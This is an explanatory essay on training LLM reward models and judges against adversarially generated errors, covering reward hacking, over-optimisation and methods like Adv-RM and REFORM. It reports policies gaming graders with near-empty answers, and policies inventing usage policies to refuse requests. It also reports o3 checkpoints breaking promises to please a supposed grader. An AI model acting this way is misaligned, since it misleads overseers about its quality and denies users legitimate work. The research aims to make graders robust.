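# Training LLM Graders on Adversarial Errors They Help to Generate

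## Graders, the errors they miss, and why training exploits them

Developers of large language models use other models, called *graders*, to score or judge what those models write. During training, the model being trained, called the *policy*, writes answers, the grader scores them, and a learning algorithm uses the scores as rewards, adjusting the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Graders are also used to pick the best of several candidate answers and to produce benchmark scores. People would do much of this work better, but training requires a grade for every answer at every step, and nobody can hire enough people for that.

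A grader does the most harm in training when it accepts a bad answer, because the policy then learns to write more like it. One proposed fix, adversarial self-generation, uses the grader or a model trained against it to search for bad answers that the grader accepts, then retrains the grader on them. Whether this should work depends a good deal on how graders learn and how optimisation affects their errors.

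### Kinds of grader

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot what an £80 jacket costs with 25% off, and the chatbot replies: "25% of 80 is 20. 80 minus 20 is 50. You pay £50."

A *reward model* takes the question and the reply and returns a single number, such as −1.3, which means little unless compared with the numbers for other replies. A *critic* describes the fault in words, for example by saying that the subtraction should give 60. A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning, so it might give 0.98 to the first sentence and 0.04 to the second. An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. If its instructions include the reference answer, £60, it may reply with just yes or no. Without a reference answer, it may give a mark out of ten or check the reply against a list of criteria, called a rubric. These categories overlap, since a judge that writes an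 explanation before giving a mark is also a critic.

A few lines of code would check the jacket example correctly every time. Model graders matter most for tasks where no such check exists, such as giving medical advice or writing an essay.

### How a reward model learns

A reward model usually learns from pairs. For each prompt x the data hold two answers and a record of which one an annotator preferred. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the conventional training objective, the Bradley-Terry loss:

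loss = −log σ(R(x, good) − R(x, bad))

R is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The σ term is the model's estimate of the probability that the annotator prefers the good answer.

If the good answer in a pair scores 2.0 and the bad one 0.5, the gap is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −1.5, σ(−1.5) is about 0.18, and the loss is 1.70. Training pushes the gap up with a force of 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.18 when the order is right and 0.82 when it is wrong. So a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely changes the model, while a pair it ranks wrongly changes it a lot. A bad answer that a grader accepts, or scores above a good one, is called a *hard negative*.

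The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers in the training data, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. It also doesn't directly constrain the scores of *out-of-distribution* answers, which are unlike those the reward model trained on. The model has to extrapolate to score these answers, and it sometimes does so badly.

### Counting the errors

The *false-positive rate* of a grader that accepts or rejects answers is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Its *discrimination* is the share of correct answers it accepts minus its false-positive rate. If a grader accepts 90 of 100 correct answers and 20 of 100 wrong ones, its false-positive rate is 20% and its discrimination is 70 points. A low false-positive rate alone doesn't show that a grader is good, because a grader that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of 0% and a discrimination of 0 points.

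Both rates are averages over a chosen set of answers, and the errors may be spread unevenly across it. A *blind spot* is a class of bad answers that a grader systematically accepts. Some blind spots cover obviously bad answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges the question, the reference answer and a "response" with no content. On a set of factual and commonsense questions, the words "Thought process:" had a false-positive rate of 67% with Qwen2.5-72B, 29% with GPT-4o and 0.5% with Claude 4. Bukharin and colleagues found a different blind spot in each of three reward models that did well on RewardBench, a standard test. One gave high scores to replies that merely repeated the prompt, another to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

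### Why a rare error becomes common

An error that turns up once in a thousand answers would hardly matter if the policy went on writing as before. Optimisation changes the proportions. Consider a policy that maximises its grader's score minus 1/t times its drift from the starting model. (Drift here means KL divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers.) The best such policy has a known form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use as an idealised version of reinforcement learning:

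new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(t × score)

In an invented example, the starting policy writes a certain empty answer once in 1,000 times, and the grader scores it 3 points above everything else. The empty answer makes up 2% of the output at t = 1, 29% at t = 2 and 89% at t = 3. The grader makes the same mistake on the same answer throughout, but the share of the policy's output that it misgrades grows from a tenth of a percent to most of it. Drawing many answers and keeping the top-scoring one does similar damage without training. In 1,000 draws from the starting policy, the empty answer has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and it is selected whenever it appears.

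An optimiser can find a grader's flaw without being told where to look. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one that found a judge's bias towards keywords on its own, because copying words was an easier way to score than being precise. Zhao and colleagues found their empty answers in the same way, when a policy in training collapsed into writing little else and the judge kept rewarding it.

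*Reward hacking* is the general term for a policy raising its score from the grader without getting better at the task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines *over-optimisation* as the way this develops over time: the score keeps improving while actual quality stalls and then gets worse.

### Over-optimisation measured

Researchers had often seen the effect before anyone measured it carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford the number of human labels a proper measurement needed, so they let a reward model of 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called it the gold model. Its verdicts supplied training pairs for smaller reward models, and they optimised policies against those. The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell. When they picked the best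 of n answers, the gold score followed

gold = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the drift, α sets the early rise, and β sets how soon the curve turns. They proposed this form after looking at n up to 1,000, then checked it at n = 60,000, and it held. β shrank smoothly as the reward model got bigger.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to out-of-distribution failure. If longer answers are always better in the training pairs, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and optimisation pushes the policy's answers past the length where that stops being true. Random noise alone could not explain the fall. If the grader's score were true quality plus independent noise, optimisation would waste some effort on the noise, but under fairly mild assumptions quality would still rise whenever the score rose. On their account, the damage comes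 from systematic errors, which one could in principle find and correct.

The same pattern appears with newer graders. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions, using the inexpensive GPT-4o mini to check answers against rubric criteria. Every 20 steps, both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The training judge's score climbed to 72%. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, so the policy was worse at step 600 than at step 240. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 21 points from its peak. Reward on the medical training questions averaged 98% over the last 200 steps, so a developer watching only that number would have seen no sign of a problem.

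The stronger judge is also a model and can make mistakes. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias would shift its whole curve and could not make it fall while the other curve rises. That's fair, but the judge's errors might change as the policy changes, and in one case they did. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold judge. Policies trained against judges that mark without reasoning first showed the familiar rise and fall. Policies trained against judges that reason first also scored very well with the gold judge, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found the policy refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then assessing its own refusal as appropriate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model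 writing this way won around 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a popular benchmark where GPT-4.1 is the judge. A high gold score that doesn't fall during training may therefore only mean that the policy has found outputs that both graders wrongly reward.

Testing a grader on a fixed set of answers is not enough to predict how well it will hold up in training. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out pairs would be equally robust. Later results from Liu and colleagues go against this as a general rule. After fine-tuning, the two types of judge they compared differed much less in their agreement with the gold judge than in the policies they produced.

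Scoring each step does not remove the problem either. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to maximise the product of a process reward model's step scores. It got 31% of a grade-school maths test right, against 71% for the same model trained on whether the final answer was correct. A second process reward model gave the reward-hacking policy's reasoning an average score of 0.03, while the one used in training gave it 0.51. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, however, there was almost no loss on the grade-school test (92.0% against 92.3%), so the harm varies a lot with the policy.

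The 2022 study left out a worse possibility, that a policy actively manipulates its grader, on the grounds that its models were too weak to do so. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned copies of them on invented documents about what the grader rewards. Later checkpoints sided with the supposed grader against users or developers more often than earlier ones did. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

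### The usual defences

The most common defence is the drift penalty already in the formula above. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. The policy reached the same gold score for a given amount of drift, but drifted less. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues saw no benefit and left the penalty out. The penalty doesn't correct the grader's errors, and a small drift can be enough to reach one. In the invented example, the policy that writes the empty answer 29% of the time has drifted no further than one that picks the best of ten answers. A second defence is to average an ensemble of graders, which cancels mistakes that only one of them makes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much error remains. If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten graders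 still leaves 55% of a single grader's error variance, and averaging a thousand leaves 50%. Disagreement between the graders cannot expose the remainder, because the graders agree on the errors they share. A third defence, regularised reward training, constrains the scores while the reward model learns. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, force the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero, which limits abnormally large ones, and they report better robustness on unseen inputs. But the constraint adds no information about which answers are bad, so a blind spot can survive if its score is not unusual.

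More preference data helps as well, slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that a policy's gain in true quality over its starting point is at most about

spread of quality × √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K the drift allowed, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(pM), further drift risks over-optimisation. Their experiments ran from 600 comparisons to 300,000, and the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √log M, a quantity that rises by a factor of only 1.4 over that range. Collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model along the way has diminishing returns too. Gao and colleagues calculate, assuming that α and β stay constant, that k rounds add an amount proportional to log k, so going from four rounds to eight buys only as much as going from one to two.

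However, the bound of Aouad and colleagues assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the quality of the answers. The theorem therefore doesn't cover pairs chosen because the current grader gets them wrong, which are the pairs that adversarial self-generation is meant to collect.

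## What adversarial self-generation is, and the argument for it

Ordinary preference data contains few pairs that the current grader gets wrong, so adversarial self-generation automates the search for them. An *adversary*, which can be a model or a search procedure, writes bad answers tailored to fool the grader in its current state. A *label source* determines which of those answers are actually bad. A retraining step adds the resulting hard negatives to the grader's training data. The adversary then starts again on the retrained grader, and each pass is called a *round*.

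Suppose a grader scoring answers about the £80 jacket with 25% off tends to accept any reply that ends by confirming its own arithmetic. An adversary rewarded for acceptance tries many wrong replies and drifts towards ones like "You pay £50, and adding the discount back confirms it." A short program computes £60 and marks these replies as wrong. Retraining the grader on a few hundred of them, alongside correct replies, lowers its scores for this kind of error. In the next round the adversary has to find another kind, perhaps replies that work out the discount correctly and then give it as the price. An adversary that didn't adapt would only produce more of the errors the grader had just learned to reject.

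"Self-generation" is a loose term, because the grader may only help to produce the errors. Sometimes it guides the search directly. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) let the reward model influence the choice of each next token, so that the search produces bad answers with high scores. Sometimes the grader supplies the attack reward, as when Bukharin and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train an adversary to write answers that their reward model overrates. The adversary and the grader may also share starting weights, and in one of their set-ups both began as the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

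Using the grader in the search helps because, as Pathmanathan and Huang argue, a reward model's mistakes depend on its architecture and training as well as on the preferences it learned from. A list of suspected weaknesses drawn up without testing the model will therefore miss some. Sharing weights between the grader and the adversary is less clearly useful, since an adversary with the same gaps in knowledge may be unable to write the errors that the grader cannot catch. The grader should not decide whether an answer is bad in any of these arrangements, because it has already accepted the answer and that verdict is in doubt.

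### Where the idea came from

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two neural networks against each other. A generator G turned random noise z into images, and a discriminator D estimated the probability that an image x came from the real data and not from G. They compared the two to counterfeiters and police. D tries to maximise, and G to minimise,

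V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over real images and the second over generated ones. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

where p_data(x) and p_G(x) are the probabilities of x under the real data and under the generator. An image three times as likely under the data as under G gets 0.75. When G reproduces the data perfectly, D gives every image exactly 1/2. A fully successful run therefore ends with a discriminator that can't tell anything apart, which is fine for someone who wants images and no use to someone who wants a grader. The original arrangement is still around. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a language model and a judge against each other, and its users can throw the judge away once training is over.

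The training program can label the discriminator's images automatically, because it knows which ones the generator made. But labeling something as generated is different from labeling it as bad. An adversary's answer to the jacket question might happen to be right, and a grader trained to detect generated answers would learn to reject it anyway.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, applied the idea to rewards and changed the label. It describes a learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function, which is normally static and cannot respond. It suggests making the reward function an agent too, one that could look for situations that the learning system counts as high-reward but a human labels as low. It adds that the checking agent must be more powerful "in a somewhat subtle sense" than the agent it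 checks. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* provides some recent support for this condition, since certain tasks needed a judge substantially larger than the generator to match training on verifiable rewards.

The agenda also warns that resistance to counterexamples addresses only some reward hacking. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. Training the robot's mess detector on trickier pictures of messes would not help.

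Bukharin and colleagues point out that the 2016 agenda did not implement its proposal, and that using human annotators in this way would be expensive and difficult. They also credit Kirchner and colleagues, whose 2024 work on prover-verifier games trained a verifier against an adversary, but only on tasks where a rule can check the answer. Interest has grown as graders have kept failing. Liu and colleagues, whose policies learned to win comparisons by using made-up refusals, say that more robust judges are likely to need adversarial training, among other things.

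### Cases near the edge

The most closely related work that involves people is CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family that points out problems in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. For each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation as if they had caught it in code review. The researchers also asked contractors to test each bug against a critic and confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This requirement was easy to meet, since a critic that catches a bug 80% of the time will still miss it at least once in three attempts about half the time, and the researchers did not strictly enforce it. Even so, the bugs became noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find. The researchers updated the contractors' critic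 twice during the project, so the data includes many bugs that targeted ChatGPT and many that targeted an early CriticGPT.

The contractor's explanation served as a label. Contractors could see the known bug when they ranked critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned from their rankings, and CriticGPT was trained against that reward model. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse, even on naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because annotators agree less about critiques when they have no known bug to check them against.

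CriticGPT's training has an adaptive adversary, a label source, retraining and a little repetition, so it counts as adversarial training. But contractors, not the model, insert the errors. This is expensive, and the inserted bugs differ from the mistakes language models make naturally. McAleese and colleagues say the natural next step is to have models insert the bugs, but they leave this to future work.

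*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, uses no adversary. It targets features, such as length, that make an answer more likely to be preferred whatever the question is. In the training data, around 60% of the preferred answers were the longer ones. The researchers paired each prompt with answers written for other, randomly chosen prompts. They labelled the pairs by construction, with an answer to the right question beating an answer to the wrong one, and two answers to the wrong question tying. The off-topic answers are as long and as well formatted as the rest, so a reward model that judges by length no longer does well.

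The scheme gives 14 new pairs for every original one, and most are too easy to be worth training on. Liu, Xiong and colleagues therefore ran their existing reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The grader only filtered randomly generated pairs and did not influence how they were generated, and there was no second round, so RRM falls outside the definition. Average accuracy on RewardBench still rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Random mismatches are weak as an attack, though. When Bukharin and colleagues tried RRM's method against one of their own reward models, it never succeeded, while their trained adversary almost always did.

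Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM to defend against the near-empty answers that fooled their judges. They started with 160,000 graded answers, sampled 20,000 of the questions and had GPT-4o mini write new solutions. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task without making progress on it, and labelled it as wrong. After checking that none of the ten near-empty answers used for testing appeared among these sentences, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the combined data.

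| Grader (all based on Qwen2.5-7B) | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No grading-specific training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on those plus the 20,000 negatives | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary grading data. The added negatives lowered the average by one point and the worst case by nearly nine. A 32-billion-parameter version did slightly less well, at 0.8% on average. Training on more negatives could have made the grader too strict, but the smaller model's agreement with human graders barely changed (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.90 with the negatives and 0.91 without). This is a good result for a simple fix. It isn't adversarial self-generation, because Zhao and colleagues already knew the weakness, chose the negatives in advance, and did not run further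 rounds against the repaired grader.

*RLAC* (2025) also sets two models against each other, but the critic attacks the policy, and the aim is to improve the policy rather than the grader. The critic reads the policy's answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false claim in a biography or a test case that a program would fail. An outside validator then checks whether the critic is right. If it is, the critic gets the reward, and if not, the policy does.

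The policy still ends up testing the critic. When the researchers froze the critic, about 81% of the claims it challenged soon turned out to be true, because the policy had learned to avoid the kinds of error the critic looked for. When the critic kept training, the figure was only about 60% by round 16. The policy trained against the frozen critic scored slightly higher on factual precision (0.825 against 0.817), but it did so by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography against 21.6. A fixed grader quickly becomes unreliable when a policy trains against it, which is the main reason the definition includes adaptation and repetition.

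### The argument in four premises

The case for adversarial self-generation can be put as four premises:

1. Search can reach the errors that matter.
2. Some label source can recognise those errors without trusting the grader under repair.
3. Retraining teaches the grader the flaw in the bad answers, and not some mark that the adversary leaves on them.
4. The repair carries over to errors that the adversary never generated.

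If all of these hold, each round removes a class of errors that a policy would otherwise have exploited, along with some similar ones, which makes the grader safer to optimise against.

An error matters in training if the policy is likely to make it and be rewarded for it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines the *exposure* of a judge's flaw as how often the starting policy writes that kind of bad answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against seven different judges. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited its judge, it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the policy almost never wrote such answers unprompted, so the researchers had to plant examples in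 its earlier training data.

An adversary rewarded only for acceptance may therefore produce answers that no policy would write. It may also collapse onto too few outputs, a problem Goodfellow and colleagues warned of in generators and called "the Helvetica scenario". Once an adversary has one reliable trick, it gains nothing by trying another until retraining blocks the first. Developers can't tell from a failed attack whether the grader is strong or the adversary is weak. If the search misses the errors that matter, the grader will survive every attack they try and then fail in training.

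Suppose the grader accepts 1,000 of the adversary's answers, 50 of them are wrong, and a separate label source makes mistakes 5% of the time. The label source will correctly flag about 48 wrong answers and incorrectly flag about 48 right ones, so half of the supposed hard negatives are good answers. This gets worse as the grader improves, because fewer of the answers it accepts are wrong. The mislabelled pairs also have a large effect on training, because the Bradley-Terry loss produces the largest gradients on pairs that the grader appears to rank wrongly. The grader therefore learns to reject good answers. *RLAC* tested an extreme case by replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones, and the policy's factual precision fell from 0.619 before training to 0.607.

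A grader is useful even when a trustworthy label source exists, because that source is usually too slow or too expensive to run on every answer, or it covers only some of the tasks, as textbook solutions cover maths problems but not customers' questions. Another way to get reliable labels is to insert the faults deliberately, as OpenAI's contractors did. Someone who has just inserted a bug knows that it is there, even if they would never have found it in another person's code.

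Generated bad answers often come from a single model and share its habits of phrasing, so a grader can lower its loss by learning to spot those habits instead of the errors. Its false-positive rate on the adversary's answers would then drop to nearly zero, but it would still miss the same errors in answers from other sources, and it would mark down good answers written in the same style.

McAleese and colleagues checked for this problem by training separate classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers did poorly, so the alterations left no obvious signs, although larger ones did steadily better. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they were presumably not relying on the same cues. A critic is also somewhat protected from this problem because it has to describe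 the bug, whereas a reward model gives only a number, which doesn't show the reason for it.

**Carrying over to new errors.** The evidence from CriticGPT on whether training on inserted bugs helps with other errors is mixed. It learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. But it did better on naturally occurring bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained with similar resources, and it was of some use outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with programming. When it criticized an answer, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. This comparison slightly favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers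 it had picked out.

If repairing one flaw doesn't help with any others, each round fixes a single flaw and the policy moves on to the next. Lyu and colleagues simulated this in four runs by rejecting one kind of bad answer with a hard-coded rule, which by design fixes nothing else. In all four, the policy went on to exploit a different flaw.

That need not make the method fail. Within the 300 steps of each main run, the policy never exploited a flaw that would initially have earned it fewer than about two rewarded answers per step. A developer with a very thorough adversary might only have to block flaws above some similar threshold, and could manage with little carry-over. Strong carry-over would likewise make up for an incomplete search. Bad labels and learned marks are harder to compensate for, because the grader learns something false from them, and more rounds with the same adversary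 and label source reinforce it.

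## Attacking a fixed reward model and retraining it

The simplest way to run a round is to freeze the reward model, attack it until there are enough hard negatives, and train a replacement on the old data plus the new pairs. Adv-RM (Bukharin and colleagues, April 2025) does this with an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. REFORM (Pathmanathan and Huang, July 2025) uses the reward model to guide the writing of each misjudged answer word by word. Neither method has people label the answers it finds, so each needs other evidence that an answer is bad.

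### How Adv-RM searches

An adversary rewarded only for the target's score would often write good answers, because good answers score well too. Bukharin and colleagues tried something close to this by training a policy on the target's score for three times as long as was useful. The policy still often wrote good answers, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. On test prompts, about 1% of its attempts met their strict definition of a successful attack, which requires the target to score the answer above average and a stronger "gold" model to score it far below average.

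Adv-RM therefore adds a second reward model. Call the target's score R1 and the second model's score R2, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversary earns

R1 − λR2, if R1 > T

R1 − 25, otherwise

where T is the average R1 of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt, and λ is 8, 10 or 12. The printed formula has "− C" in the second line and the appendix sets C to −25, which taken literally would add 25 points for a failed attack. Bukharin and colleagues explain that the constant is there to make failure always pay less than success, so they must have meant a penalty of 25.

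Here are four invented answers to one prompt, with λ = 8 and T = 0.2:

| Answer | R1 | R2 | R1 − R2 | R1 − 8R2 | Attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and both models score it well | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −8.1 | −8.1 |
| Good, but the target overrates it | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| Bad, and only the target overrates it | 0.6 | −2.0 | 2.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Bad, and both models score it low | −0.3 | −3.0 | 2.7 | 23.7 | −25.3 |

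With equal weights, the second answer would earn the highest reward, even though it is a good answer and the two models differ only in how highly they score it. Multiplying R2 by 8 fixes this, but the fourth answer then earns the most without having fooled either model. The threshold rules out the fourth answer, which leaves the third as the adversary's best option. With the misprinted sign, the fourth answer would earn 24.7, again the highest reward.

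Failed answers keep R1 in their reward, so an answer just under the threshold earns a little more than one far below it, which rewards the adversary for getting closer. A penalty of 25 doesn't quite guarantee that every success earns more than every failure. With λ = 12, a successful answer with an R2 of 2.5 earns R1 − 30, which can be less than a failed answer earns. But the second model rates that successful answer as excellent, so it matters little if the adversary avoids it.

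The adversary starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model. It writes four answers to each prompt, and the learning algorithm reinforces those that receive higher rewards than the others. A filter then keeps answers from the whole training run that have R1 above T and R1 − λR2 more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's answers. If R1 − λR2 were normally distributed, about one in 40 of the starting policy's answers would meet the second condition.

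Suppose the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary answers. Then R1 − 8R2 has a standard deviation of about 7.2, the cut-off is about 14.2, and the third answer in the table passes with a value of 16.6. Since its R1 is 0.6, it would have passed with any R2 below −1.7. The filter therefore depends almost entirely on R2, so the second reward model effectively supplies the labels, and they can be no more accurate than its scores.

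Removing parts of the method shows how much each one matters. The full attack met the strict definition 93% of the time. Without the filter the figure was 73%, with equal weights it was 16%, and without the threshold it was zero, as the table would lead one to expect. (The removals may be cumulative, in which case the last two figures overstate the effect of a single part.)

### How often the attack works

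Bukharin and colleagues first attacked a reward model they had trained themselves. The second model was a copy trained on the same data in a different random order. The attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Many of a reward model's exploitable errors must therefore be accidents of a particular training run, since the second model doesn't share them.

They then attacked three leading reward models of the time. Four annotators compared 50 pairs of answers for each attack method without knowing which method had produced them. An attack counted as a success when the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the annotators thought was worse. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, also acted as judges.

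| Target | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Over-trained policy, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The samples are small, but the gap between the methods is far larger than the standard errors, which are five or six points on most of the human figures. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, reached between 13% and 20% with the human judges. It was designed to change a classifier's output while preserving the text's meaning, and an answer that keeps its meaning is rarely much worse than the original.

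An adversary with 8 billion parameters fooled a reward model with 340 billion. Finding a grader's errors can evidently be much easier than building a grader without them, at least when a second reward model guides the search. The attacks barely transferred between reward models, so a developer would need to train a new adversary for each one.

People judged that 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter target had worked, while Llama 405B judged that 24% had. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial answers may fool the LLM judges as well. Their scoring rule also lowers the LLM judges' figures, because a judge has to prefer the same answer in both orders of presentation. Either way, someone who relied on Llama 405B to confirm hard negatives would have discarded most of them.

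### Retraining, and what it improves

Each answer that passes the filter becomes the rejected half of a new training pair. The preferred half is an ordinary answer from the starting policy whose R1 is above average for that prompt but lower than the adversary's. Nobody compares the two answers to check that the preferred one is better. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data (adding more made the results worse) and train a new reward model from scratch. They then train a new adversary against that model and repeat the process.

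The attack succeeded less often against each new reward model, and the researchers stopped after two rounds because it was "no longer successful". That result applies only to this procedure, in which an adversary with the same starting weights and the same kind of reward looks for disagreement with a second reward model. A longer search, a different starting model or a person with a good idea might still have succeeded.

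The attack can also fail when both reward models overrate the same bad answer. If a gibberish answer has an R1 of 0.6 and an R2 of 0.5, its reward is 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, so the adversary learns to stop writing it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss answers that every reward model involved gets wrong. The attack's failure after two rounds is therefore fairly weak evidence that the reward model is sound.

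Policy training is a better test because it uses a different optimiser and different judges. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on human preference data, with and without the adversarial pairs, and trained policies against them. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model then scored the policies' answers to 128 held-out prompts. When the reward model had been trained with the adversarial pairs, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with a conventional reward model.

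However, in a synthetic version of the experiment, where a gold reward model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, Adv-RM improved the best policy only slightly. Most of the benefit was a slower decline after the peak. A developer who always stopped training at the right moment would therefore gain little from Adv-RM. In practice, that moment is hard to identify because the training score keeps rising past it, so a wider margin for error is useful.

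Some of this benefit is available without an adversary. Bukharin and colleagues call RRM, which pairs prompts with answers to other prompts, quite a strong baseline in the same experiment, even though its mismatched answers never worked as attacks. So an answer evidently doesn't have to fool the current grader to be useful in training the next one. Adv-RM was still clearly more stable than RRM, and a developer could use both.

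It is also a little surprising that the adversary's answers help at all. They contain things like gibberish and missing punctuation, while the over-trained policy's faults were closer to excessive formatting. If the reward model had only learned to reject gibberish, retraining it wouldn't have affected a policy that never wrote gibberish. The retrained model may have learned something broader, such as to give unfamiliar text lower scores in general.

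The retrained reward model stayed about as accurate on ordinary comparisons. Its overall RewardBench score went from 83.29 to 83.99, with a gain of about three points on difficult chat questions and a loss of about one on easy ones. Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep, so the small overall gain shouldn't be given much weight. It is more telling that the score changed so little even though the reward model had become two to three times as durable in training.

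Adv-RM takes about three times as much compute as a conventional run, at 672 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips against 224. A conventional run spends 32 GPU-hours training the reward model and 192 training the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 for the adversary and 32 for the new reward model, so two rounds add 448. The total doesn't include training the second reward model or trying several values of λ, both of which would increase it.

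### REFORM: letting the reward model steer

Most of the compute in an Adv-RM round goes to training the adversary. REFORM avoids this training by changing how an existing language model selects its words. It looks for bad answers that score too high, as Adv-RM does, and also for good answers that score too low.

Pathmanathan and Huang search for good answers that the reward model scores low. They start with a language model that writes acceptable answers, such as refusals of dangerous requests. At each step, it proposes its five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward model scores the answer so far with each candidate added, and the search picks a candidate that lowers the score without making the text too strange. Since every candidate comes from this language model, the finished answer should still be acceptable. In the paper's example, a user asks how to make a bomb,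 and the reply "It's dangerous" becomes "It's DANGEROUS", which the reward model scores lower.

The search chooses the token w that minimises

r(answer so far + w) − α log π(w)

where r is the reward model's score, π(w) is the probability that the language model gives to the token, and α sets how much fluency counts. Less likely tokens have a more negative logarithm, so the second term penalises them.

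In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, the first release of this work, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) printed that term with a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens. Suppose α is 0.5 and the search must choose between "DANGEROUS", with a probability of 0.1 and a reward of −1.5, and a garbled spelling, with a probability of 0.001 and a reward of −2.0. The search picks the lower total. With a minus sign, the totals are −0.35 and 1.45, so it picks "DANGEROUS". With a plus sign, they are −2.65 and −5.45, so it picks the garbled spelling. Pathmanathan and Huang printed a minus sign in a later workshop version, and their code favours likely tokens in both directions of search, so the plus is almost certainly a misprint.

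The code also differs from the formula in how it chooses tokens. It converts the five rewards into probabilities, adds the language model's own probabilities, and samples from the result, so the search favours the worst-scored token but doesn't always choose it.

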